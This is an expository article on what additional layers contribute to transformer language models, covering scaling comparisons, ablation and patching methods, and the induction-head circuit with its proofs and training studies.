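# What explains the gains from additional layers in transformer language models

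## What a layer does and what has to be explained

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The network is a stack of layers that have the same form but different weights, and the text passes through them in order. The number of layers is the model's depth. Models with more layers usually predict text better, but researchers disagree about what the extra layers do.

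The loss, the standard measure of prediction, is the negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in a text.

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The loss is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so reducing the loss by 0.1 nats reduces perplexity by roughly 10 per cent. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of tokens to reduce the loss.

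### Inside one layer

Each token enters the stack of layers as a vector whose length is the model's width. The vector at each position runs through the whole stack, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that read from the stream and add to it.

The attention block is the only place where information moves between positions. It contains several heads, and each head takes a weighted average over the current position $t$ and the positions before it:

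$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_V x_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the vectors that the head compares. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions get weight, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from them. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to expand it, usually to four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original width.

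Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as follows:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

The residual stream entering the layer is $h_l$, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a block. This design is called Pre-LN because it normalises the input of each block and adds the output directly to the stream. All the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues examined use it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by an output matrix and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

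The layer's update is $a_l + m_l$. Adding up the equations for a model with $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final vector is a plain sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers wrote. Much of the disagreement about depth comes down to how one should read this sum. The terms might be nearly independent, in which case layer 30 would add much the same vector whether or not layer 12 had run. Or layer 30 might need what layer 12 wrote. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, put the difference into a formula. If $g_i(h)$ is the whole update that layer $i$ makes to a stream $h$, then for an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ the quantity to look at is

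$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

When $\delta_{ij}$ is large, the two layers compose, meaning that the later layer's computation builds on the earlier one's, but when it is zero, they do not. The equations of a layer allow both cases, so the number of layers sets only an upper limit on how many steps can build on each other before the model outputs a token.

### What changes when the depth changes

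"More layers help" is an ambiguous claim, because an extra layer brings three things at once: more parameters, more computation per token and one more step in the sequence. Separating them takes some arithmetic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the weights in a standard transformer. Attention needs four matrices of size width × width (for queries, keys, values and output), and the MLP needs two of size width × 4 width. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared for each layer:

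$$N \approx 12 \times \text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$$

The count leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The rule is approximate, but it still works for newer designs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a model with 36 layers of width 2,048. The rule gives 1.81 billion parameters for this model, and the reported figure is 1.9 billion.

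A model with 24 layers of width 1,024 has about 12.6 million parameters in each layer and about 302 million across all layers. At least three different experiments could test whether 48 layers would be better. The rest of the table uses Kaplan and colleagues' estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Operations per training token | Training tokens |
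|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 1.8 billion | T |
| Doubled depth, same width | 48 | 1,024 | 604 million | 3.6 billion | T |
| Doubled depth, same parameter count | 48 | 724 | 302 million | 1.8 billion | T |
| Doubled depth, same width and same total compute | 48 | 1,024 | 604 million | 3.6 billion | T/2 |

Adding layers at fixed width also increases the parameter count and the compute per token. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when data and training time are not the limit, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Their law has no term for depth, so if a 48-layer model of width 1,024 has a loss 5 per cent lower than the baseline's, its parameter count alone would predict that improvement.

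At a fixed parameter count, a deeper model has to be narrower. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so doubling the depth divides the width by $\sqrt 2$. Kaplan and colleagues compared such models and found that shape mattered little. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. They noted that this indifference to depth would follow if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones. But by their own power law, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about one and a half times as many parameters, so even a "weak" dependence on shape could be large enough to matter to a developer.

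*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) holds the parameter count fixed in a different way, by keeping the width constant and shrinking the inner dimension of the MLP as layers are added. Every layer then has the same attention block, but deeper models have more attention parameters in total and thinner MLPs. Part of an apparent depth effect can also come from counting embedding parameters. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embedding matrix has 51 million parameters at width 1,024 and 36 million at width 724. When they included embedding parameters in the count, the loss appeared to depend strongly on the number of layers. When they excluded them, models of different depths fell on nearly the same curve, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

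Models with equal parameter counts use only roughly equal compute per token, because attention also compares positions with one another, and the compute this takes grows with depth × width × context length. In the example above, the 48-layer model of width 724 uses about 3 per cent more compute per token than the baseline at a context of 1,024 tokens, and about 17 per cent more at 8,192. For this reason, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote their own function for counting operations in *Gemstones*. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, and compared them at equal compute. Deeper models reached a lower loss for a given number of operations. Wider models reached a given loss in fewer GPU hours, which McLeish and colleagues attributed largely to how their software divided the work among processors. Operations are therefore the better unit for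 studying what layers do.

### The correlation

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models, meaning models without later training for chat, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores for open models. Deeper models generally scored higher. The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicted the score from depth, width and the inner dimension of the MLP. They left out total parameters because that number correlates so closely with the other three. Depth was still a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and it remained so when they rescaled the variables and when they grouped the models by family to account for differences in quality between developers. They concluded that "making models deeper does make them better".

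The regression does not support that conclusion. With width and MLP size held constant, an extra layer still adds 12 × width² parameters, so the coefficient on depth, like any fixed-width comparison, mixes the effect of depth with the effect of size. Leaving out total parameters was a sensible response to the correlation among the predictors, but it removed the one variable that might have separated the two effects. The data probably would not have allowed that separation anyway, because McLeish and colleagues plotted the shapes of well-known industry models and found that most lie along a single line of width against depth.

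The regression also has no term for the number or quality of training tokens, and a developer may well use more and better tokens for its largest model, which is usually also its deepest. Grouping by family does not remove these differences within a family. A small p-value is evidence that the coefficient differs from zero but does not measure its size, and the leaderboard reports benchmark scores, not loss. The leaderboard therefore establishes that depth and performance go together in the models people build. Measuring how much of that is due to the layers as steps, and how much to everything else that changes with depth, requires other methods.

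### Training matched models

The most direct method is to train models from scratch that differ in depth and as little else as possible. Petty and colleagues did this at three sizes, 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, training each model on about 131 billion tokens. The best models had 5, 12 and 24 layers, in order of size, and the one-layer models had 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times their perplexity. These gaps of 0.46, 0.62 and 0.69 nats are large, and parameter count cannot account for them because it was fixed within each size class. Most of the gain came from the first few layers, and moving from one layer to two reduced perplexity far more than moving from two to four.

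Performance got worse again in the deepest models of each class, starting roughly where the MLP's inner dimension fell below the model's width. The very thin MLPs may have caused this decline, and it might have started at a different depth if something other than the MLPs had been shrunk to offset the extra layers.

Larger comparisons disagree about whether more depth helps. Li and colleagues found that moderately greater depth at a fixed parameter count improved benchmark results, and chose 36 layers for Index-1.9B on that basis. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report the opposite at greater depth. Their 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The deeper model was 7 per cent smaller, but by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent that should raise the loss by only 0.01 or 0.02 nats at the losses usual for such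 models. Either 64 layers were too many for that width, or the deeper model trained badly, perhaps because a learning rate that suits one shape may not suit another. A single pair of runs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Matched training measures how large the gain is but not what mechanism produces it. One model's loss may be half a nat lower than another's because it composes more steps or because it averages more estimates, and the losses would be the same in either case. To identify the mechanism, researchers examine and alter the internal computations of a trained model.

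### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

An ablation replaces a component's output with a less informative value. If the loss rises, the rest of the computation depended on that component. The replacement value matters a good deal, and several are in use.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. In a Pre-LN model, zeroing both blocks of a layer gives $h_{l+1} = h_l$, which is the same as skipping the layer. Kim and Lim call this identity ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the objection that zero has no special status for a trained network. If a head adds the same constant vector to every text, later layers will have adjusted to that constant during training, so removing it does damage unrelated to any information in the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeroed activations are typically unlike those that occur in training, unless developers trained the model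 with layers missing at random.

Mean ablation avoids part of the problem by replacing the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of texts therefore determines what the ablation tests. If the reference texts all follow one sentence pattern but contain different names, mean ablation deletes the information about which name appeared but keeps the information that a name belongs there. Csordás and colleagues apply a version of mean ablation to the stream itself. They replace one token's vector at one layer with an average over many school-level maths problems to find the last layer at which that token's own content still affects the answer.

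Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different text, so every inserted value is one the network really produces. Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that minimizes the loss.

Skipping a layer mixes two effects, since the layer's update goes directly into the final sum and also changes the input of every later layer. To isolate the latter, Csordás and colleagues run a prompt once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped, and for each later layer $l$ they compute

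$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

where the bars mark the run with the skip. The fraction is near zero when layer $l$ adds the same update either way. They take the maximum over all tokens and prompts, on the ground that a deep computation might need some layers only rarely. This makes a low value rather strong evidence that two layers work independently; a high value may come from a single unusual token.

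Ablations can overstate a component's importance by producing unnatural activations, or understate it because other components make up for some of what was removed, an effect called self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* examines. Ablations are also limited as evidence about depth, because removing one layer from a trained 48-layer model does not produce the model that training with 47 layers would have. The remaining layers were trained with the missing one present. A layer that can be skipped with little damage may therefore still have been useful in training, and a shallower model might have managed without a layer whose removal does a lot of damage.

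Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run of the same model. For example, one might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the residual stream at the last token of the tower's name after layer 10, then insert that vector at the corresponding place in a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the prediction changes from Rome to Paris, the vector was enough to determine the city. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is. One can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a vector from an altered prompt into the normal run to see what stops working. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes zero and mean ablation as related to this second form.

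Patching supports causal claims, but only about the difference between the two prompts, here one landmark versus another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that changing the measure of success or the way the prompt is altered could lead to different interpretations of the same model. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones rather than adding random noise.

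The logit lens changes nothing in the model. It takes the residual stream after layer $l$ and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to it straight away, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_{\text{out}}\big)$$

The writer nostalgebraist proposed the lens in a 2020 blog post. Comparing $p_l$ with the model's actual output at each layer shows how the prediction forms. Csordás and colleagues count how many tokens appear in the top five of both. A close match at layer 40 of 80 means that the later layers mostly adjust an existing prediction. A poor match is less informative, because the stream may hold the answer in a form that the output matrix can't read until later layers transform it. The lens is also purely descriptive. A token that is readable at layer 40 may play no part in what layer 41 does.

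### The rival accounts

The explanations on offer are these, and several could be true together:

- Layers help because attention heads compose, with a head in a later layer using what an earlier head wrote, as in the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.
- Layers are steps in a sequence, and some problems need many of them; in the multi-hop experiments of *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), a model with one layer fewer needed about twice as many heads and a larger width to do equally well.
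- Most layers make small and similar corrections to one prediction, and a deeper model is better because the errors of more layers average out, as *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues.
- Standard training and the residual design leave the later layers with little influence, so that present models gain less from depth than the architecture would allow.
- Extra layers help mainly because they hold more parameters, which would do nearly as much good in a wider model of the same depth.

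## How two attention layers make an induction head

The induction head is one case of composition between attention heads that researchers understand down to the individual matrices. After text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found induction heads in small models, but only in those with at least two layers.

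"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies transformers with zero, one and two layers and no MLPs, typically with 12 heads of size 64 in each layer and a context of 2,048 tokens. Removing the MLPs takes away most of a standard transformer's parameters, but it makes the arithmetic simple. Apart from normalisation, the model is linear once the attention weights are fixed, so its output is a sum of terms, one for each path from input tokens to predictions.

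### Zero layers and one layer

A model with zero layers turns the current token into a vector $e_t$ and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$. It gets no information from earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". The term $W_U e_t$ is also present in every deeper model, since $e_t$ is part of the final sum.

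Adding one layer of attention heads gives

$$\text{scores}_t = W_U\, e_t + \sum_{h}\sum_{s\le t} \alpha^h_{ts}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h\, e_s$$

Elhage and colleagues divide attention head $h$ into two circuits. The query-key circuit computes the scores $(W_Q^h e_t)\cdot(W_K^h e_s)$, which determine the attention weights $\alpha^h_{ts}$. The output-value circuit, $W_U W_O^h W_V^h$, turns an attended token into a change in the prediction. Each circuit amounts to a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

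Together, the two tables give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the probability of "mind". Most heads in their one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. Copying lets even a one-layer model make some use of its context. In one common case, a name like "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. A head at "R" can attend back to the whole name and predict "alph".

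Splitting the work between two tables also produces errors. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the table for where to attend and the table for the effect on the output have only the source token in common.

A more serious limit here is that the score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and how far apart they are. If the current token is the second A, the score for the position holding B is the same whether the token just before B was A or something else. A one-layer head can therefore copy B because B often follows A in the training data, but it cannot use the fact that B followed A earlier in this text.

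### The circuit, token by token

A second layer helps because its heads read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already written to. The first layer's output can affect a second-layer head in three ways. In Q-composition it changes the head's queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys; both affect where the head attends. In V-composition it changes the information the head moves. An induction head needs only K-composition.

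For example, a text might contain the name "Dursley" and later reach another "D". The tokenizer splits the name so that "urs" follows "D", so "D" is A and "urs" is B.

1. At the position of B, a first-layer head attends to the previous position, finds A and adds a copy of A's identity to the stream. The vector there is now $e_B + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_A$, where $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is the product of that head's output and value matrices.
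2. At the second A, a second-layer head forms its query from $e_A$, the current token.
3. It compares this query with the key at every earlier position. At the position of B, the part of the score that matters is

$$\big(W_Q^{(2)} e_A\big)\cdot\big(W_K^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_A\big)$$

The second head's attention score for B's position is large when the token that the first head wrote there matches the current token. The second head then attends to that position, reads $e_B$ through its value matrix, and raises the score of B in the output.

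The second head's key depends on the first head's output, while its query and value can both come straight from token embeddings. The second head uses two parts of the same vector, finding the position by what the first head wrote there and copying the token from its original embedding. If it finds no match, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of transformers with hand-set weights, work through a longer sequence.

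| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Written by the first-layer head | none | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Matches the final A | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Three positions match, holding C, B and C. A head that scores all matches equally puts a third of its attention on each, so C gets two thirds and B gets one third. Yang and colleagues add a small preference for later positions, so the most recent match scores highest. The prediction is C in either case.

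*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs can approximate an induction head arbitrarily closely, with an error that does not grow with text length. In the construction, the first layer uses only the tokens' positions, and the second uses only their identities.

Trained models contain the same circuit, at least when they are small. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this size to read a list of item-label pairs and then give the label of a queried item. They found in its weights that the first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended by matching the token the first had retrieved, and the output layer read off what the second had copied.

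Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though they could not rely on knowing which tokens usually follow others. The matrices also had the expected form in all the induction heads, with the matching term strongly favouring identical tokens and the output-value circuit favouring copying. However, the summary statistic used to show this measures an average tendency and can miss tokens that behave differently.

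The real circuit was somewhat more complicated than the four steps above. A software bug had affected the original diagram of which heads compose, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that store position information in the residual stream can also build an induction head in a second way. A first-layer head could fetch the position of the earlier A, and a second-layer head could then attend to the next position. This circuit uses Q-composition and also takes two layers.

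### Why one layer is not enough

The argument about pairs of tokens explains why a single head cannot implement this circuit. But a one-layer model has many heads, and an MLP after them could process their combined output, so the model might solve the task by a quite different method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that any one-layer method needs a very large model.

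They define the task as follows. The input is a sequence of $n$ tokens $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$. At each position $i$, the model must output the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of $\sigma_i$, or a special "none" symbol if there was no earlier occurrence. They measure a model's size as $h \times m \times p$, the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision in each number. The theorem states that a one-layer transformer that solves the task on every input, even with only three different symbols, must satisfy

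$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know $f_{i^*}$. Alice may send Bob one message, without knowing $i^*$, and Bob cannot reply. She has to send at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them whenever he wanted a bit where they differ.

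Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob imagine the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

in which the symbols $f_i$ are Alice's bits. Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. (These are symbols in the sequence, not embeddings.) If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The earlier "?" comes directly before Alice's third bit, so the correct output at the end is 1. In general, the transformer's last output is the bit that Bob wants.

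Bob can't run the transformer alone, since he does not know Alice's bits. But each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and he can assemble it from two parts:

$$\text{output} = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

$A$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors at Alice's positions, and $Z_A$ is the total of their weights before normalisation. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same quantities for Bob's positions and the final "?". Both people know that the last token is "?", so Alice can compute the query and every weight at her positions. She sends the average $A/Z_A$, a vector of $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of $Z_A$. Rounding each number to a constant multiple of $p$ bits is accurate enough, so her message for all $h$ heads takes $C \times hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant.

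With that message Bob can compute the output of every head, apply the rest of the model and read off $f_{i^*}$. But any message that always lets him do this has at least $k$ bits, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The bound holds whatever function the model applies after the attention heads, so adding an MLP there does not avoid it. When the MLP runs, the contribution from Alice's positions must already contain all $k$ of her bits, because nothing computed at those positions depended on which bit Bob wanted.

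The argument fails with a second layer because, after the first, the vector at each of Alice's positions can include the symbol just before it, which Bob chose. Alice can no longer compute her part of the second layer's sums by herself. The model can now mark the right bit before the final position collects it, so it needs to carry only one bit. Sanford and colleagues note that when the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols, two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision, which is exponentially less than one layer requires.

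Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution for models of ordinary size. A one-layer model with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has a size of about 147,000 by the theorem's measure, while the minimum size it sets for an input of 2,048 tokens is at most about 1,000. The theorem also covers only models that are right on every input, and a language model can lower its loss by being right most of the time. Whether ordinary models need a second layer therefore has to be judged from training experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers to solve an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

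### Longer patterns

Matching a single token is a crude way to find a relevant earlier passage. The word "the" may have occurred fifty times, so a model would do better to look for places where the last three or four tokens all match. One might expect longer patterns to require more layers, and for a while the best known constructions suggested something similar.

Researchers study the question with Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. Each test sequence comes from a chain with newly drawn probabilities, so a model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. It can find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ symbols and count what came next. With $k=1$, this is what the induction head described above does.

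Earlier two-layer constructions by Nichani and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used $k$ heads and a number of heads that grows with the pattern, respectively. Rajaraman and colleagues (2024) used only one head per layer for every $k$, but needed three layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced this to two layers, still with one head per layer for every $k$.

To compare passages of $k$ symbols, the model needs two summaries. One describes the $k$ symbols before each earlier position $n$, and the other describes the last $k$ symbols of the text, which ends at position $T$. With $e_n$ now standing for a vector that has a 1 for the symbol at position $n$ and zeros elsewhere, the summaries are

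$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{n-i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i}, \qquad u_T = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i\, e_{T-i}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i}$$

The weights triple with each step back, so different passages give different mixtures. For $k=2$, the summary of a text ending in A B is three quarters A and one quarter B, and a text ending in B A gives the reverse. The last layer compares $u_T$ with every $v_n$ and attends most strongly where they are equal, which happens only where the preceding $k$ symbols are the same.

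Rajaraman and colleagues used one layer to compute $u$, another to compute $v$ and a third to compare them. The 2025 construction computes only $v$ with attention. The first layer's MLP then derives $u$ from $v$ by dropping the oldest symbol, adding the current one and rescaling. The MLP can identify the oldest symbol because that symbol's weight, $3^k$, is greater than the sum of all the other weights. The 2025 construction also reduces the leading term in the parameter count from 15 to 9 times the width squared.

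So this task does not need a third layer, because an existing MLP can do the step that seemed to require another attention layer. In 2025, *What One Cannot, Two Can* called its result the tightest known relation between depth and Markov order. The result shows only that suitable weights exist, and those weights are impractical for language. The construction needs a width of six times the vocabulary size, plus three, or about 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the precision of each number has to grow with $k$. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds a solution, but only for a simplified model and chains of order one. In an experiment, a two-layer model trained on chains of order three had attention patterns that resemble those in the construction.

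Wang and colleagues proved that two layers with wide enough MLPs can also match passages that are similar but not identical, for a broad class of similarity measures. In their bound, the width needed increases with the length of the text. A model can therefore make more sophisticated comparisons by using wider MLPs instead of more layers.

### What the mechanism predicts about depth

Layers beyond the second must help for some reason other than induction heads. If induction heads were the only benefit of depth, loss would fall sharply between one layer and two and then stay flat, provided that the two layers were wide enough. In the matched models of Petty and colleagues, loss does drop sharply at the second layer, but the best models were all deeper than two layers. The drop at the second layer also does not measure what induction heads contribute, because a second layer allows every other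 kind of composition too, including those that involve MLPs.

A deeper model can have more induction heads or give them better inputs, but neither gain comes from extending the two-step circuit itself. More heads would also fit into a wider layer, and the benefit of better inputs comes from whatever the earlier layers compute. Further layers can be required, however, when a text chains lookups so that the result of one is the starting point for the next.

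V-composition is another candidate. When a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved, the pair acts like a single additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Such a pair could, for example, attend to the subject of the previous clause. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the depth. With 12 heads per layer, two layers have 144 pairs and 48 layers have about 162,000. Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of these pairs in their two-layer model by saving the attention patterns from a normal run, then rerunning the model with those patterns fixed and all paths through two heads removed. The loss changed little. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, but they ran this experiment only on a two-layer model, and virtual heads need at least two layers to exist.

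## What induction heads explain in trained models

Induction heads need only two layers, but they might still account for much of the advantage of deeper models if those models used them more or gave them better inputs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might produce most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning means that a model predicts better because of information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The evidence is strong in small models and much weaker in large ones. Even if the claim held for every size, it would explain little of the gain beyond two layers, because they measured about the same amount of in-context learning in a two-layer model as in one with 40 layers.

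### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning by comparing the loss at two places in a text:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average loss on the 50th token and $L_{500}$ the average loss on the 500th. A model that makes good use of the 450 tokens in between has a high score. The study tracked this score through the training of 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and the large ones ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

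"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" counts a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token a more likely prediction. The paper defines these heads by behaviour because the circuit could not be read from the weights of models with MLPs.

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss curve also had a visible bump at this point, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

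The model's predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect if it had started copying. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, it became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence shows only that these changes happened at about the same time, and other things may have changed then too. Olsson and colleagues raise the most serious alternative. Larger models have room for many kinds of composition between heads, and if all of them form during the phase change, the other kinds could together matter more than induction. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

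### Smeared keys

A better test is to change whether a model can form induction heads and see whether in-context learning changes too. Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the heads' keys. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets one number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is close to 0, the key at "urs" in "Dursley" is really the key of "D". A head at a later "D" can then find that position by matching "D" with "D", and the value it copies still comes from "urs". The previous-token head has nothing left to do, so one layer is enough. (The lower bound for one-layer models does not apply here, since its proof needs keys that do not depend on the preceding token.)

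One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than they otherwise would. The added parameters cannot explain this. The small models had 12 heads per layer, and the change added one parameter per head to a layer that, with an MLP, has about 7 million. The ordinary one-layer model lacked access to the preceding token when deciding where to attend.

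The experiment shows that this access is enough to produce the jump in the score. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not establish whether large models still rely on the same mechanism at the end of training.

### Ablations in small models, correlations in large ones

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each setting one head's output to zero at one point in training. They kept later heads' attention patterns unchanged from the normal run, because removing a previous-token head would otherwise have disabled the induction heads too. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

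Removing most of the other heads raised the score. This can happen because the score is a difference between two losses. A damaged model predicts worse overall, which leaves more tokens where context can improve its predictions, so a bad model can still have a high score.

For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues rated the causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong, but the evidence that they account for most of it as only medium. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because of the cost, so their evidence there was limited to correlations during training and examples of individual heads. One head in the 40-layer model copied random sequences as other induction heads do, but also attended to the right word when the text repeated a sentence in English, French and German. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines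 built from the same template as the current line, even though the words differed. So some induction heads match by meaning or category. These examples don't show how much of a large model's loss depends on induction heads.

Even in two-layer models, the simple copying rule does not fully explain what induction heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the finding in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's effect on the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches of one token preserved about 65 per cent, and including matches of two tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's effect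 unexplained.

### Why the change is abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms by controlling parts of a model while it trained. They used two-layer attention-only models with eight heads in the second layer. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the two classes. The labels were random for each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. Accuracy stayed for a while at about 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing between the sequence's two labels, and then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent.

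Singh and colleagues tested whether the first layer contributed directly to the prediction. They kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors at their normal values and removed the first layer's outputs from the sum that produces the prediction. Accuracy fell only to 99.98 per cent, so the first layer mattered almost entirely through its effect on the second, a clear case of composition. Earlier in training, first-layer heads had also contributed directly.

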